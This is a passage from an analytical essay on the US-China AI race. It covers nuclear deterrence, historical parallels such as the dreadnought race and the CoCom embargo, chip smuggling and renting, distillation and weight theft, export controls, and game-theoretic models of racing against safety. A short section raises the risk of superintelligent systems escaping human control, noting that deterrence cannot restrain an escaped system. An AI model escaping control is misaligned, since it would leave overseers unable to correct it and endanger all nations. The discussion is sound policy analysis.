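In his chapter, Fearon argues that even superintelligence probably couldn't remove a well-prepared rival's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons. The attacker would have to destroy almost every weapon in one surprise attack, or stop almost every one from reaching its target. Suppose the rival has 200 weapons and the attacker has a 99 per cent chance of disabling each one (the numbers are invented). The chance of disabling them all is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13 per cent. If AI raises the success rate per weapon to 99.9 per cent, the chance of disabling them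 all rises to 82 per cent, which still leaves almost one chance in five of losing a city. To be 99 per cent sure of disabling them all, the attacker would need a success rate of 99.995 per cent per weapon. Since nobody can rehearse such an attack realistically, the attacker wouldn't know how close it was to that rate.

This calculation assumes that each weapon survives or fails independently of the others. An attack on the system that carries launch orders might disable many weapons at once, and this seems the most plausible way for AI to change the result. Fearon replies that governments can disconnect these systems more thoroughly from outside networks and use random codes printed on paper. A rival whose communications failed could also restore them later.

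He is even more sceptical about a perfect missile defence. A rival could use decoys or missiles that change course unpredictably, or deliver its weapons without missiles. Russia is already developing a nuclear-powered torpedo called Poseidon, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defences. Some limits also apply to any intelligence. For example, if a general chooses a line of attack by tossing a coin in private, no AI can know the choice before the general gives the order.

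If Fearon is right, a country that is far behind in AI can still resist the leader's demands by threatening nuclear war, provided it cares enough about the stakes. He compares such a crisis to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk. His argument is a strong reply to Bessent's claim that nothing would matter if China won. It also weakens the case for MAIM, since a government that trusts its nuclear weapons has less need to sabotage anyone's data centres.

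But Fearon's argument applies mainly to countries that have secure nuclear arsenals and time to improve them. He accepts that AI could make existing arsenals more vulnerable, and that rushing to repair them would itself be dangerous. A lead in AI could also matter a great deal in fights over territory that neither nuclear power would risk its cities for. He gives the example of China using better targeting to disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan.

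Hendrycks and Khoja are less confident that nuclear deterrence would survive. They think the leader's main advantage would be that it could keep producing new weapons faster than others could respond, so ruling out the weapons people can imagine today is not enough. Nobody can disprove this argument, but governments can't use it to judge how much danger they are in. Fearon thinks policy discussion becomes impossible if people are free to assume AI has any power that physics allows.

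Leaders' beliefs could matter more than whether those beliefs are correct. Karl Mueller of RAND, whose chapter in the same volume covers ways to prevent attacks on AI projects, points out that a government might attack because it wrongly feared losing its ability to retaliate. A country that boasts about its AI lead may therefore make itself less safe, even if the lead could never disarm a rival.

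An AI lead could also endanger the country that holds it. Fearon says he has no considered view on whether AI systems might escape human control, so his argument doesn't address this risk. During the Cold War, a superpower could relax if its rival's weapons programme failed, but if a country fails to control a superintelligent system, its rivals may suffer as much as it does. Rivals therefore have to worry about the leader's mistakes as well as its ambitions, and even the leader's allies might want the project to stop.

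The leader is the first to build each more powerful system, so it can't learn from anyone else's accidents. The threat of retaliation doesn't help against a system that has escaped, because there is no hostile government to deter.

### Where the comparison still helps

Inspectors can track enriched uranium because it is a physical material that few countries can make. Advanced chips are also physical, and few companies can make them, so Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to treat them much like enriched uranium, tracking where they are and stopping smugglers. To solve MAIM's problem with red lines, Abecassis suggests in MIRI's essay drawing the line at the production of advanced chips or at their concentration in large data centres. A rival can monitor either much more easily than a model's abilities. The drawback is that this would delay some of the benefits of advanced AI.

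The comparison with uranium is limited because developers keep finding ways to build equally good AI with fewer chips, while the amount of uranium in a bomb doesn't shrink much from year to year. As a hypothetical example, if the number of chips needed halved every year, a project that takes 100,000 chips today would take 12,500 in three years. A rule that applies only to projects with more than 50,000 chips would then no longer cover it.

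Chips also have far more civilian uses than highly enriched uranium. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, two other contributors to the RAND volume, point out that military and civilian AI are often functionally identical. Inspectors who examined the systems closely enough to tell them apart would learn military and commercial secrets. Counting chips avoids part of this problem, since an inspector could confirm how many a data centre holds without examining its software. The count would show roughly how much AI a country could build or run, but not how the country was using it.

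Another reason not to think of chips as bombs is that a seller may be able to keep some control over them. Brundage discusses hardware that others could switch off remotely, though engineers would have to ensure this didn't create unacceptable risks to privacy and security.

The other useful lesson from the Cold War is that a country can be safe without being ahead if it can withstand an attack. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would also watch Chinese progress closely, invest enough to avoid falling far behind, and protect its data centres and infrastructure so that a surprise attack would achieve little. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) likewise puts resilience ahead of either winning the race or slowing it down. Mazarr expects superintelligence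 to arrive gradually and unevenly, which would give countries time to adapt. His plan would offer much less protection if one country pulled far ahead within a few months.

Mazarr wants to make AI projects harder to attack, while Hendrycks and Khoja fear that a heavily protected project would look like a bid for dominance. They have less reason to disagree about protecting hospitals, power stations and the systems that control nuclear weapons. Better defences for these would make a country less afraid of its rival's lead without making its own AI projects harder to stop.

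## Whether a technological lead can be kept

A lead in AI gives a country security or time only while it lasts. America's atomic monopoly lasted four years, but two other leads lasted longer. Britain stayed ahead at sea before the First World War by building more ships than its rivals, and the West tried to stay ahead of the Soviet Union by refusing to sell it technology.

### Britain and the dreadnought

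In 1889 the British government adopted the two-power standard, under which its navy would have at least as many battleships as the next two largest navies, those of France and Russia, combined. Parliament voted £21.5 million for 70 ships, ten of them battleships, and ministers hoped that such a large programme would discourage competition. France and Russia built more battleships in response.

In December 1906 the Royal Navy completed HMS Dreadnought. It carried ten 12-inch guns where earlier battleships had four, and its steam turbines made it about three knots faster. It outclassed every other battleship afloat, including Britain's own. Britain had about forty modern battleships of the earlier type and Germany had roughly half as many, so Britain's lead of about twenty ships now counted for less, and its lead in the new type was only one ship.

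Admiral Fisher had good reason to push the ship through. Japan and the United States were already planning ships with similar guns, so the old fleet would soon have lost its value anyway. By going first, Britain gained a lead of almost three years over Germany, whose first dreadnought entered service in October 1909.

The German parliament voted for bigger shipbuilding programmes in 1906 and 1908, the second of which raised the pace to four large ships a year. In 1909 the British Admiralty feared that Germany was secretly building even faster. It asked for six new ships and the Treasury's allies offered four, but the government eventually agreed to eight. Germany had built far fewer ships than the Admiralty feared. A leader can also underestimate its rival, as American officials later did when they expected the Soviet Union to take longer to build an atomic bomb.

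Britain kept its naval lead over Germany, with 29 dreadnoughts and battlecruisers to Germany's 17 when war began in August 1914. But its naval budget had risen from about £31 million in 1907 to more than £50 million, and by 1912 it had replaced the two-power standard with a margin of 60 per cent over Germany alone. It could accept this smaller margin because it had settled its quarrels with France in 1904 and Russia in 1907. British ministers had discussed an alliance with Germany around 1900, but Germany had since become the likely enemy.

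Britain's shipyards and tax revenue mattered more to its naval lead than its existing ships, which one new design could make obsolete. Germany also had to pay for a large army, and in 1913 its navy minister, Alfred von Tirpitz, accepted a ratio of battleships close to the one Britain wanted. In AI, the nearest equivalent to the shipyards is the supply of advanced chips. However, a German dreadnought cost about as much to build as a British one, whereas a country can often follow the leader in AI for much less than the leader spent.

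### The embargo on the Soviet bloc

In 1949 the United States and its allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, to keep militarily useful technology from the Soviet bloc. It met in Paris and eventually had 17 members, but no treaty bound them. The members agreed on lists of restricted goods, and each enforced the rules at home. Any member could veto an exception. They dissolved the committee in March 1994.

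The CoCom embargo may have delayed Soviet computing. At the end of the 1960s, the Soviet government decided to copy IBM's System/360. IBM had delivered the first of these machines in 1965, and Soviet-bloc factories began mass-producing their version in 1972, when IBM was already selling the next generation. Copying saved the Soviet Union a lot of research, but it also kept Soviet computers years behind. The embargo can't have caused the whole lag, because Soviet factories were also bad at making reliable electronics in large numbers and their managers had little reason to risk a new product.

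Much Western technology reached the Soviet Union despite the embargo. In 1981 and 1982 a KGB officer, Vladimir Vetrov, gave French intelligence about 4,000 documents on a Soviet programme to collect it. A 1985 American government assessment, *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology*, concluded that more than 5,000 Soviet military research projects a year benefited from such material. It cited a Soviet estimate that documents on the F-18 fighter had saved five years of development.

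Companies also broke the rules for money. In the early 1980s, Toshiba Machine of Japan sold the Soviet Union large milling machines that could shape quieter submarine propellers, and the Norwegian company Kongsberg supplied the computers to control them. The sale was worth about $17 million. CoCom learned of it only in December 1985, from an employee of a trading company involved in the deal. Some Soviet submarines had become quieter before the machines arrived, so the damage is hard to measure, but repairing it was likely to cost the American navy far more than the sale was worth.

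American reviews of the controls generally recommended narrowing them. In 1976 a Pentagon task force under Fred Bucy of Texas Instruments recommended protecting design and manufacturing know-how ahead of finished products. In 1987 a panel of the National Academy of Sciences accepted the need for controls but estimated that they had cost the American economy $9.3 billion and 188,000 jobs in 1985. These reviews are better evidence of the embargo's economic cost than of how many years it added to the technological lead.

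China is harder to embargo than the Soviet Union was, because it makes much of the world's electronics and trades with almost every country. But the most advanced chips require extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. Fred Bucy, whose 1976 report to the Pentagon recommended controlling manufacturing know-how and key equipment rather than most finished products, would probably have restricted these machines first.

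### How chips and computing power get through

China can obtain American computing power by smuggling chips or by renting them abroad. The usual unit for adding up different chips is the H100-equivalent, the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip, which first shipped in 2022.

The largest known smuggling case involves servers made by the American company Super Micro Computer. According to the Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of them in 2024 and 2025, claiming they were for its own use, then had them repacked in unmarked boxes and sent to China. To fool inspectors, the smugglers allegedly filled a warehouse with thousands of dummy servers and used a hair dryer to move labels and serial numbers.

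The $2.5 billion often given as the value of the smuggled servers is the value of everything the front company bought. Prosecutors allege that about $510 million worth of servers reached China in a few weeks of April and May 2025, and say that most of the rest went there too. One defendant, Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty in October 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). Super Micro's co-founder, Wally Liaw, denies the charges, and the company is not a defendant. The front company provided 5% of Super Micro's revenue over those two years (The Wire China, 2026, *Inside Job*). Export controls rely on sellers to check their customers, including some that may be among their biggest.

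Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's computing power. It uses two methods. The first starts from publicly alleged cases, which add up to almost 300,000, and assumes that investigators and journalists find about a quarter of what is smuggled, while allowing for false allegations and chips that never reached China. The second multiplies the number of dealers on China's grey market by their likely sales. The true figure could be between 290,000 and 1.6 million, mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected.

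Trade statistics also suggest large-scale smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

Until November 2026, Chinese companies could also rent chips in other countries, in most cases legally. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that Alibaba and ByteDance trained models in Southeast Asian data centres, and that Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese provider $1.2 billion to use 15,000 Nvidia B200 chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts China's total at about 2.7 million H100-equivalents, including what it rents from Western companies, while Epoch's figures imply about two million inside China. The difference suggests that China rents about 700,000, roughly as many as it has smuggled, but this estimate is rough because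 the two totals come from different groups.

### How knowledge gets through

Distillation lets a developer copy a rival's work without buying any of the rival's chips. The developer sends the rival's model a huge number of questions, records the answers and trains its own model to give similar ones. The developer never sees the internals of the rival's model, and it copies only the abilities that its questions bring out.

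In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington*. The average was about 670 exchanges per account, so many of the accounts could have looked like ordinary customers. Anthropic competes with these companies, but it also quotes a former ByteDance researcher who said that Chinese labs use distillation as a shortcut to avoid building their own supply of training data.

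The number of exchanges doesn't show how many months they saved. ChinaTalk estimates that China would be 13 or 14 months behind without copying, which implies that copying roughly halves the gap. Distillation is also limited because a developer still needs a lot of computing power to train on the answers and can't start until it has access to the rival's model.

Stealing the model itself would be much faster. A model is a long list of numbers called weights. A trillion weights, stored at one byte each, take up one terabyte, which a thief could send over a 100-megabit-per-second connection in about 22 hours. Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can close most of it overnight by stealing weights, and argues that AI companies are not on track to protect themselves from a determined government. There is no good public estimate of how much China has gained from stolen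 weights. A theft would wipe out the lead on the day it happened, but the thief would still need chips to run the model, and would have to steal again or do its own research to match the next one.

Employees can steal plans as well as models. In January 2026, a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing trade secrets about Google's AI chips and data centres while he was involved with Chinese companies.

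Most knowledge about AI spreads legally. Researchers still publish many of their methods, and Americans learn from Chinese developers, who also publish a great deal. In 1982 a National Academy of Sciences panel considered whether the US government should restrict university research to keep it from the Soviet Union. The panel found that open science accounted for little of the harmful leakage and recommended "security by accomplishment", meaning staying ahead by doing better research. That advice is harder to apply to AI because competitors can start using a published method within weeks.

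People take knowledge with them when they change jobs. Liang Mong-song, a former senior engineer at the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, became joint head of its Chinese competitor SMIC in 2017 and helped it make much more advanced chips. Yao Shunyu left OpenAI and became Tencent's chief AI scientist in 2025. Nobody can measure how many months these moves saved the new employers, but an experienced researcher knows which approaches failed, and companies rarely publish their failures.

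Even a follower that steals nothing has an easier job than the leader. It knows that the result is possible, can skip many dead ends, and pays less because methods improve. If better methods cut the computing power needed for a given result to a quarter each year, a developer that arrives six months later needs only half as much computing power. This is one reason a cheap Chinese model doesn't prove that China has caught up. Amodei made this argument in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* in January 2025. He thought DeepSeek made chip controls more important, although its low costs had persuaded many people that the controls were useless.

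### What the export controls have done

American policy on selling chips to China has changed direction several times:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Commerce Department restricts sales of advanced AI chips |
| October 2023 | It extends the restrictions to more chips |
| April 2025 | It requires a licence for the H20, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier rules |
| July 2025 | It allows H20 sales again, and China then restricts imports |
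| December 2025 | President Trump announces that Nvidia may sell the much stronger H200 |
| January 2026 | Commerce Department begins to consider H200 licences case by case |
| November 2026 | It restricts the renting of chips abroad |

The January rule could allow up to one million chips into China, according to IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026). McGuire calculated in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that three million H200s would give China more computing power in 2026 than it could produce itself in any year before 2028 or 2029.

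The November rule closes much of the gap that allowed Chinese companies to rent advanced chips. It requires a licence to supply such chips to any data centre in the world that gives a Chinese-owned company access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs Loaded Assumptions in US AI Policy* (2025) equates 790 million of these units with about 50,000 H100s, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s, and Tencent's deal in Japan was many times larger.

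The rule also requires licences for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil and, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the United Arab Emirates, with exceptions for some companies. It came into force on 19 November, and Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) advises companies to use the next 90 days to work out whether their existing operations need authorisation. The government will decide applications case by case, so it could approve many of them. The rule's effect could not be judged by December.

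Supporters of controls have a strong case on the quantity of chips. Anthropic's figures for Huawei's output, 4 per cent of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027, come from McGuire, who meant them to be generous to Huawei. They assume that Huawei makes two million AI chips in 2026 and four million in 2027. If it makes half as many, its output is under 3 per cent of Nvidia's in 2026 and 1 per cent in 2027. Epoch AI used a different method and reached a similar result for 2026. It expects Huawei to make 1.5 million chips, equal to 880,000 H100s, against 23 million H100-equivalents from Nvidia.

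Huawei's most urgent problem is a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to an AI chip. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimates that SMIC and others could produce tens of millions of processors a year if they used all their advanced capacity for Huawei, but most would be useless for lack of memory. Epoch thinks Huawei's output could stay at about 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028 if it had only Chinese memory. Smuggling in ten times China's domestic supply would raise that to only about 11 per cent in 2028.

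Chinese executives largely agree that the chip shortage hurts. Anthropic quotes one at a large cloud company who called the effect of supplying restricted American chips "huge, really huge" and dismissed the idea that imports would slow China's drive for self-sufficiency. McGuire notes that DeepSeek has repeatedly called computing power its main constraint. Executives who want to buy American chips have an interest in saying this, but they would be unlikely to want them so much if Huawei's were as good.

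The opposing argument is that export controls push China to build what it can no longer buy. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that the controls may even be speeding up China's progress in AI, because its engineers have learned to use limited computing power more efficiently. Anthropic replies that more chips also help a developer find better methods. That is convincing unless Chinese engineers discover an important method and keep it secret.

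Huawei expects its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to about $12 billion in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* (2026). The article also reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, says his company's share of the Chinese market has fallen to zero. Without the export controls, much of Huawei's chip revenue would probably have gone to Nvidia, and Huawei can now spend some of it on developing better chips.

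A country's share of its own chip market can grow even if its production doesn't, however. Forkast reports a prediction that Chinese companies will supply 55 per cent of China's AI chips by 2027, up from 17 per cent in 2023. A country that makes 17 chips and imports 83 has a domestic share of 17 per cent. If imports fall to 14, the share rises to 55 per cent even though the country still makes only 17 chips. China is making more chips, but the percentage doesn't show how many more.

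It is also doubtful that American controls created China's wish for self-sufficiency. China launched its national chip fund in 2014 and its Made in China 2025 plan in 2015, well before the restrictions of 2022. When Washington allowed sales of the H20 chip again, Beijing discouraged Chinese companies from buying it. McGuire thinks this was a bargaining tactic to get better chips, but Beijing may have wanted to protect Huawei. If so, relaxing the controls would not make China give up on its own chip industry.

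The controls have therefore probably kept China very short of chips for several years, but also given its chipmakers a captive market that will help them later. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how soon AI becomes decisive, as Ding's argument about timing implies.

### How far the gap has moved

Chinese models were furthest behind just after the current boom began. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and Chinese developers took about a year or more to match it. In January 2025, Amodei judged DeepSeek's model to be close to American models seven to ten months older. Early in 2026, Epoch AI calculated that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. The gap of about six months in late 2026 is close to that average.

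The lead has lasted, in that no Chinese model has taken first place on Epoch's index. But it hasn't grown, even though the gap in AI chip output has widened. Anthropic hopes for a lead of 12 to 24 months. Twelve months would be close to the largest gap since 2023, and 24 would be far larger. The export controls contributed little to the large early gap, since Nvidia was still selling China slightly weakened versions of its best chips until October 2023.

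A simple calculation shows why extra chips buy so few months. McGuire reports that the computing power used to train the leading models has grown about 4.2 times a year. If better methods also make each chip four times as productive every year, effective computing power grows about 17 times a year. A follower that knows the same methods but has only a fraction of the leader's chips reaches the leader's present level after

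months behind = 12 × log(leader's compute ÷ follower's compute) ÷ log(yearly growth)

| Leader's compute compared with the follower's | Months behind if effective compute grows 17 times a year | Months behind if it grows 4 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 times | 5 | 11 |
| 9 times | 9 | 19 |
| 17 times | 12 | 25 |
| 290 times | 24 | 49 |

The first row uses Parrack's comparison of one leading American lab with one Chinese lab, and its estimate of a five-month lead is close to the measured gap. The match may be partly luck, because nobody knows the growth rates precisely, but the larger point doesn't depend on the exact figures. When AI improves this fast, doubling the leader's advantage in chips adds only about three months to its lead. If AI improves more slowly, the same advantage in chips adds many more months.

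The calculation assumes that the follower learns every new method immediately. A follower that had to discover the methods itself would be further behind, which is why Anthropic wants to stop copying as well as smuggling. If ChinaTalk is right about the effect of copying, stopping it completely could produce a lead of just over a year. That is unlikely, and a 24-month lead would need something more, such as a sudden acceleration that only the leader could exploit.

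The controls may yet have a larger effect. Data centres last for years, so Chinese companies are still using chips they bought before the rules tightened. Epoch expects Huawei to use up its stockpile of foreign parts in 2026, and Chinese companies may find it harder to rent chips. Ahmed's forecast of a nine-month gap assumes effects like these. If the gap is still about six months at the end of 2027, it will be hard to argue that tighter controls can produce a 12-month gap.

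### What a firm can keep secret

Once a company sells a model, its competitors can see what the model can do and know that those abilities are possible. The company can keep its method secret for somewhat longer. On 12 September 2024, OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model that worked through problems in a long chain of reasoning before answering. OpenAI hid most of that reasoning from users, partly to protect its advantage. DeepSeek showed a similar model ten weeks later, on 20 November. On 20 January 2025, about four months after the o1 preview, DeepSeek released R1 and described how it had trained the model.

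A company can better protect its lead by keeping a model off the market. Competitors can't distil a model they can't use, and limited release to trusted partners, as with Mythos, makes copying harder. But staff still know what the company has built, and California, where most of the leading American developers are based, doesn't enforce most agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. Engineers can be punished under trade-secret law for taking files, but those who leave will still remember which experiments worked.

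A lead lasts much longer when it depends on machines and long practice. Engineers around the world understand how ASML's most advanced machines work, and chipmakers have used them in mass production since 2019, yet Epoch doubts that China will have its own before 2030. Understanding the machines is little help without the mirrors, lasers and suppliers needed to build them. AI companies have some know-how of this kind, in running training jobs across tens of thousands of chips, but far less than chipmakers do.

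A company with good enough security could keep a model's weights secret for years, but by then they would be out of date. A company that keeps its best model to itself gives up revenue it needs to buy chips for the next one. Anthropic says that Chinese developers are also starting to keep their best models closed, so American companies may soon know less about how far ahead they are.

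## Whether a lead makes AI development safer

Even a lead of a few months could make AI safer if the state or firm that held it spent the time on safety work. But it may prefer to get further ahead, or may feel too threatened by its rivals to stop. Researchers have studied this choice with mathematical models since at least 2013, and the leading American companies had to make it in 2026.

### How much safety a lead buys

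*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability and chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete precautions). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins, so a weaker team can win by taking fewer precautions. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works rather than causing a disaster, so a level of 0.7 means a 30 per cent chance of disaster.

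A team counts its own success as 1 and a disaster as 0. It counts a rival's success as 1 − e, where e measures enmity. The team doesn't mind which team succeeds if e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

Suppose there are two teams that know each other's capability. The leader is ahead by Δ and has chosen safety level s. The follower can let the leader win, which is worth s(1 − e) to it. Or it can win by cutting its own safety level to just under s − Δ, which is worth about s − Δ. It prefers to cut safety if

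s − Δ > s(1 − e), which means s > Δ / e

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without giving the follower a reason to do this, so it chooses

s = min(1, Δ / e)

The leader's safety level is therefore its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1:

| Lead | Enmity | Leader's safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 | 0% |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 50% |

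In the top row, the follower gets 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 if it lets the leader win, and 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 if it overtakes, so it gains nothing by cutting safety. If the leader raised its safety level to 0.7, the follower would get 0.42 by letting the leader win and 0.5 by overtaking.

Doubling the lead makes the leader completely safe, but doubling the enmity as well cancels the improvement. American chip controls and talk of dominance could lengthen the lead but also make China more afraid of losing. Nobody has measured the enmity between the two governments, but Bessent's claim that nothing would matter after a Chinese victory implies a value close to 1. At that value, the leader is completely safe only if its rival couldn't catch up even by dropping every precaution.

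In this model, a lead is the amount of safety the follower would have to sacrifice to catch up, not a number of months. A six-month lead is therefore large if the precautions take a few days, as Alexander estimated for modest safety laws, and small if they take two years.

### Hidden capabilities and extra teams

The result changes if teams don't know how strong their rivals are. Armstrong and colleagues also considered teams that know only their own capability, and teams that don't even know that, perhaps because nobody yet knows how hard the problem is. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when enmity is 0.4 and each team's capability is a random number between 0 and 1:

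| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 50% |
| Only its own | 52% | 68% |
| Everybody's | 35% | 60% |

The safest case is when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that can't tell whether it is ahead or behind has little reason to think that cutting safety would change the result. If the teams know everyone's capability, they may find that they are almost level, and the leader then has to drop most of its precautions. A team that knows only its own capability always has to allow for a close rival. At higher levels of enmity, this can be safer than every team knowing everyone's capability.

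Extra teams usually make the race more dangerous because they shrink the lead. On average, the best team leads the second best by a third of the capability range when there are two teams, but by only a sixth when there are five. The exception is when skill matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability. If capabilities range from 0 to 4 instead of 0 to 1, the chance of disaster falls from about 4 per cent with two teams to 2 per cent with five, because only weak teams take risks and the best of five is rarely weak.

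In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) examine races between states to deploy a dangerous military technology. They find that these races are usually more dangerous when a small advantage is likely to decide the winner, as many advocates of a large lead believe is the case with AI. They also find that revealing capabilities leads states that are far apart to compete less, but leads closely matched states to cut safety drastically. They conclude that in most cases a race is less risky when every state's capability is public than when each state knows only its own.

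American companies fall between these two cases. They publish test results for the systems they sell, but a company may have a stronger one that its competitors know nothing about. The top position in Epoch AI's index changes often, which suggests that the companies are close. If so, the model predicts that the leading company will take few precautions, even while the United States is well ahead of China.

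### When the laggard takes the risk

In *Racing to the Precipice* only the winner can cause a disaster, so a team that has fallen far behind is harmless. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) model a race in which either side can cause one. Two states each decide whether to deploy a new technology straight away or wait until they understand it better. If they are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is too weak to have much chance of winning, the laggard waits. If they are very hostile and the laggard is fairly close, it deploys straight away. In that case, the danger to both states falls if the laggard catches up, because it no longer needs to take that risk.

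A simplified example with invented numbers shows why distance and hostility both matter. The leader will win unless the laggard deploys a risky system now. The system has a 30 per cent chance of winning the race for the laggard and a 20 per cent chance of causing a disaster. For the laggard, winning is worth 0, a disaster −1 and losing −e, where e is larger the more hostile the rivals are. Its expected payoff is −0.2 − 0.5e if it deploys the system and −e if it waits, so it deploys if e is more than 0.4. If it is further behind and has only a 5 per cent chance of winning, it deploys only if e is more than 0.8.

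A moderate lead over a hostile rival could therefore be more dangerous than either a very large lead or none. China is about six months behind in AI, close enough for a gamble to seem worthwhile if its government came to believe losing would be a disaster. China might stop trying to win if it were several years behind, though Katzke and Futerman would expect it to consider sabotage instead.

Stafford and colleagues also find that making a risky technology safer can reduce the danger by less than expected, or even increase it. A state that thought the most powerful version too dangerous to use may use it once it is somewhat safer. If this happens in AI, the leader or its rival will deploy more powerful systems, which will undo some of the safety that the leader gained by using its lead well.

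### Newer models of racing and slowing down

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team chooses a safety level once, but real companies can slow down, watch what their competitors do and speed up again. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time. Safety knowledge improves at a steady rate, and whenever the more advanced firm is ahead of that knowledge, there is some risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits.

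If the risk is low, both firms race. If it is high, constant racing is no longer stable, and the firms can keep to a safe pace without a law requiring it. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome is possible, depending on what each firm expects the other to do. Suppose that profits grow by 10 per cent a year if both firms race and by 5 per cent if both keep to the pace of safety research. Both firms then do better at the slower pace if racing carries a risk of disaster above about 5 per cent a year, but each might still race because it expects the other to.

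Under the pacing strategy, a firm that starts ahead moves some distance beyond what is safe, then pauses until safety knowledge or its rival catches up. The rival races the whole time. This is roughly what people who want a lead for the sake of safety hope for, except that the leader pauses because a disaster would destroy its own business, and it may let its rival catch up.

Pacing becomes harder if firms can hide new capabilities for a while, because a firm that secretly speeds up can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. Amodei says, for example, that Anthropic began holding Mythos back in February 2026, two months before it gave selected partners access.

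At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said "I think so" when asked whether he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Amodei said he would also prefer that, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) quote this exchange in *Racing to Ruin* and analyze why coordination is hard. In their model, firms can stop developing but can't start again. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both stop at or before a definite level of technology. If they find out too slowly, they may never stop, in which case disaster is eventually certain.

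Trust matters as well as information. A firm may suspect that its rival is reckless and will never stop:

- With little trust, the firms race until there is a disaster.
- With moderate trust, they may either stop at once or race to disaster.
- With a lot of trust, two sensible firms are very unlikely to race forever.

Better monitoring can backfire at moderate levels of trust. If two rival firms each know they will quickly find out when the other stops, each can wait for the other to stop first. Even faster monitoring solves this problem.

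These findings are consistent because they concern different kinds of information. A company has a reason to cut back on safety if it learns that its rival is level with it, but a reason to stop if it learns that the rival has stopped. Outside evaluators would therefore help most by reporting whether companies were keeping to an agreed pace, without revealing how close the competitors were.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study how firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. They find that when the same total resources are spread over more firms, the industry puts more into speed, and AGI is more likely to end in disaster when it arrives. They also find that once the market is large enough, firms race even though they expect reaching AGI to leave them worse off on average. Presumably each firm keeps going because dropping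 out would not stop the others.

### A race with numbers

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much faster companies go because they are competing. The scenario follows three companies from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Many of the inputs come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes AI scenarios, and Gan warns that they are not estimates of the real risk:

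| What the companies do | Length of this period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Four or five companies race | 15 months | 81% |
| Three companies race | 18 months | 75% |
| Two companies race | 28 months | 53% |
| Three follow a common rule, with at most 12 months' delay | 30 months | 47% |
| Three act separately, with no prize for speed | 55 months | 12% |
| Three follow a common rule, with no limit on delay | 69 months | 6% |

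The companies hurry for two reasons. Each counts only a third of the danger its speed creates, since a catastrophe would also destroy its competitors, and each improves its chance of commercial leadership by arriving early. A racing company accepts another month's delay only if the delay removes 33 times as much risk as a common rule would require.

Gan attributes most of the hurry to the commercial prize, but this result depends heavily on the assumed strength of the competition. Gan set it so that racing companies would spend half their computing power on research, and the other forces in the model were far too weak to account for that much. With a lower starting risk of 25 per cent, the prize accounts for between a fifth and two-thirds of the difference, depending on which force Gan removes first.

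The 69-month figure is also extreme, because the companies would nearly stop research, using less than a thousandth of their computing power for it.

The row with a 12-month delay is more useful, because 12 months is America's entire lead over China by Amodei's highest estimate. In Gan's scenario, using that lead to delay cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 47 per cent, a large reduction that still leaves a very large risk.

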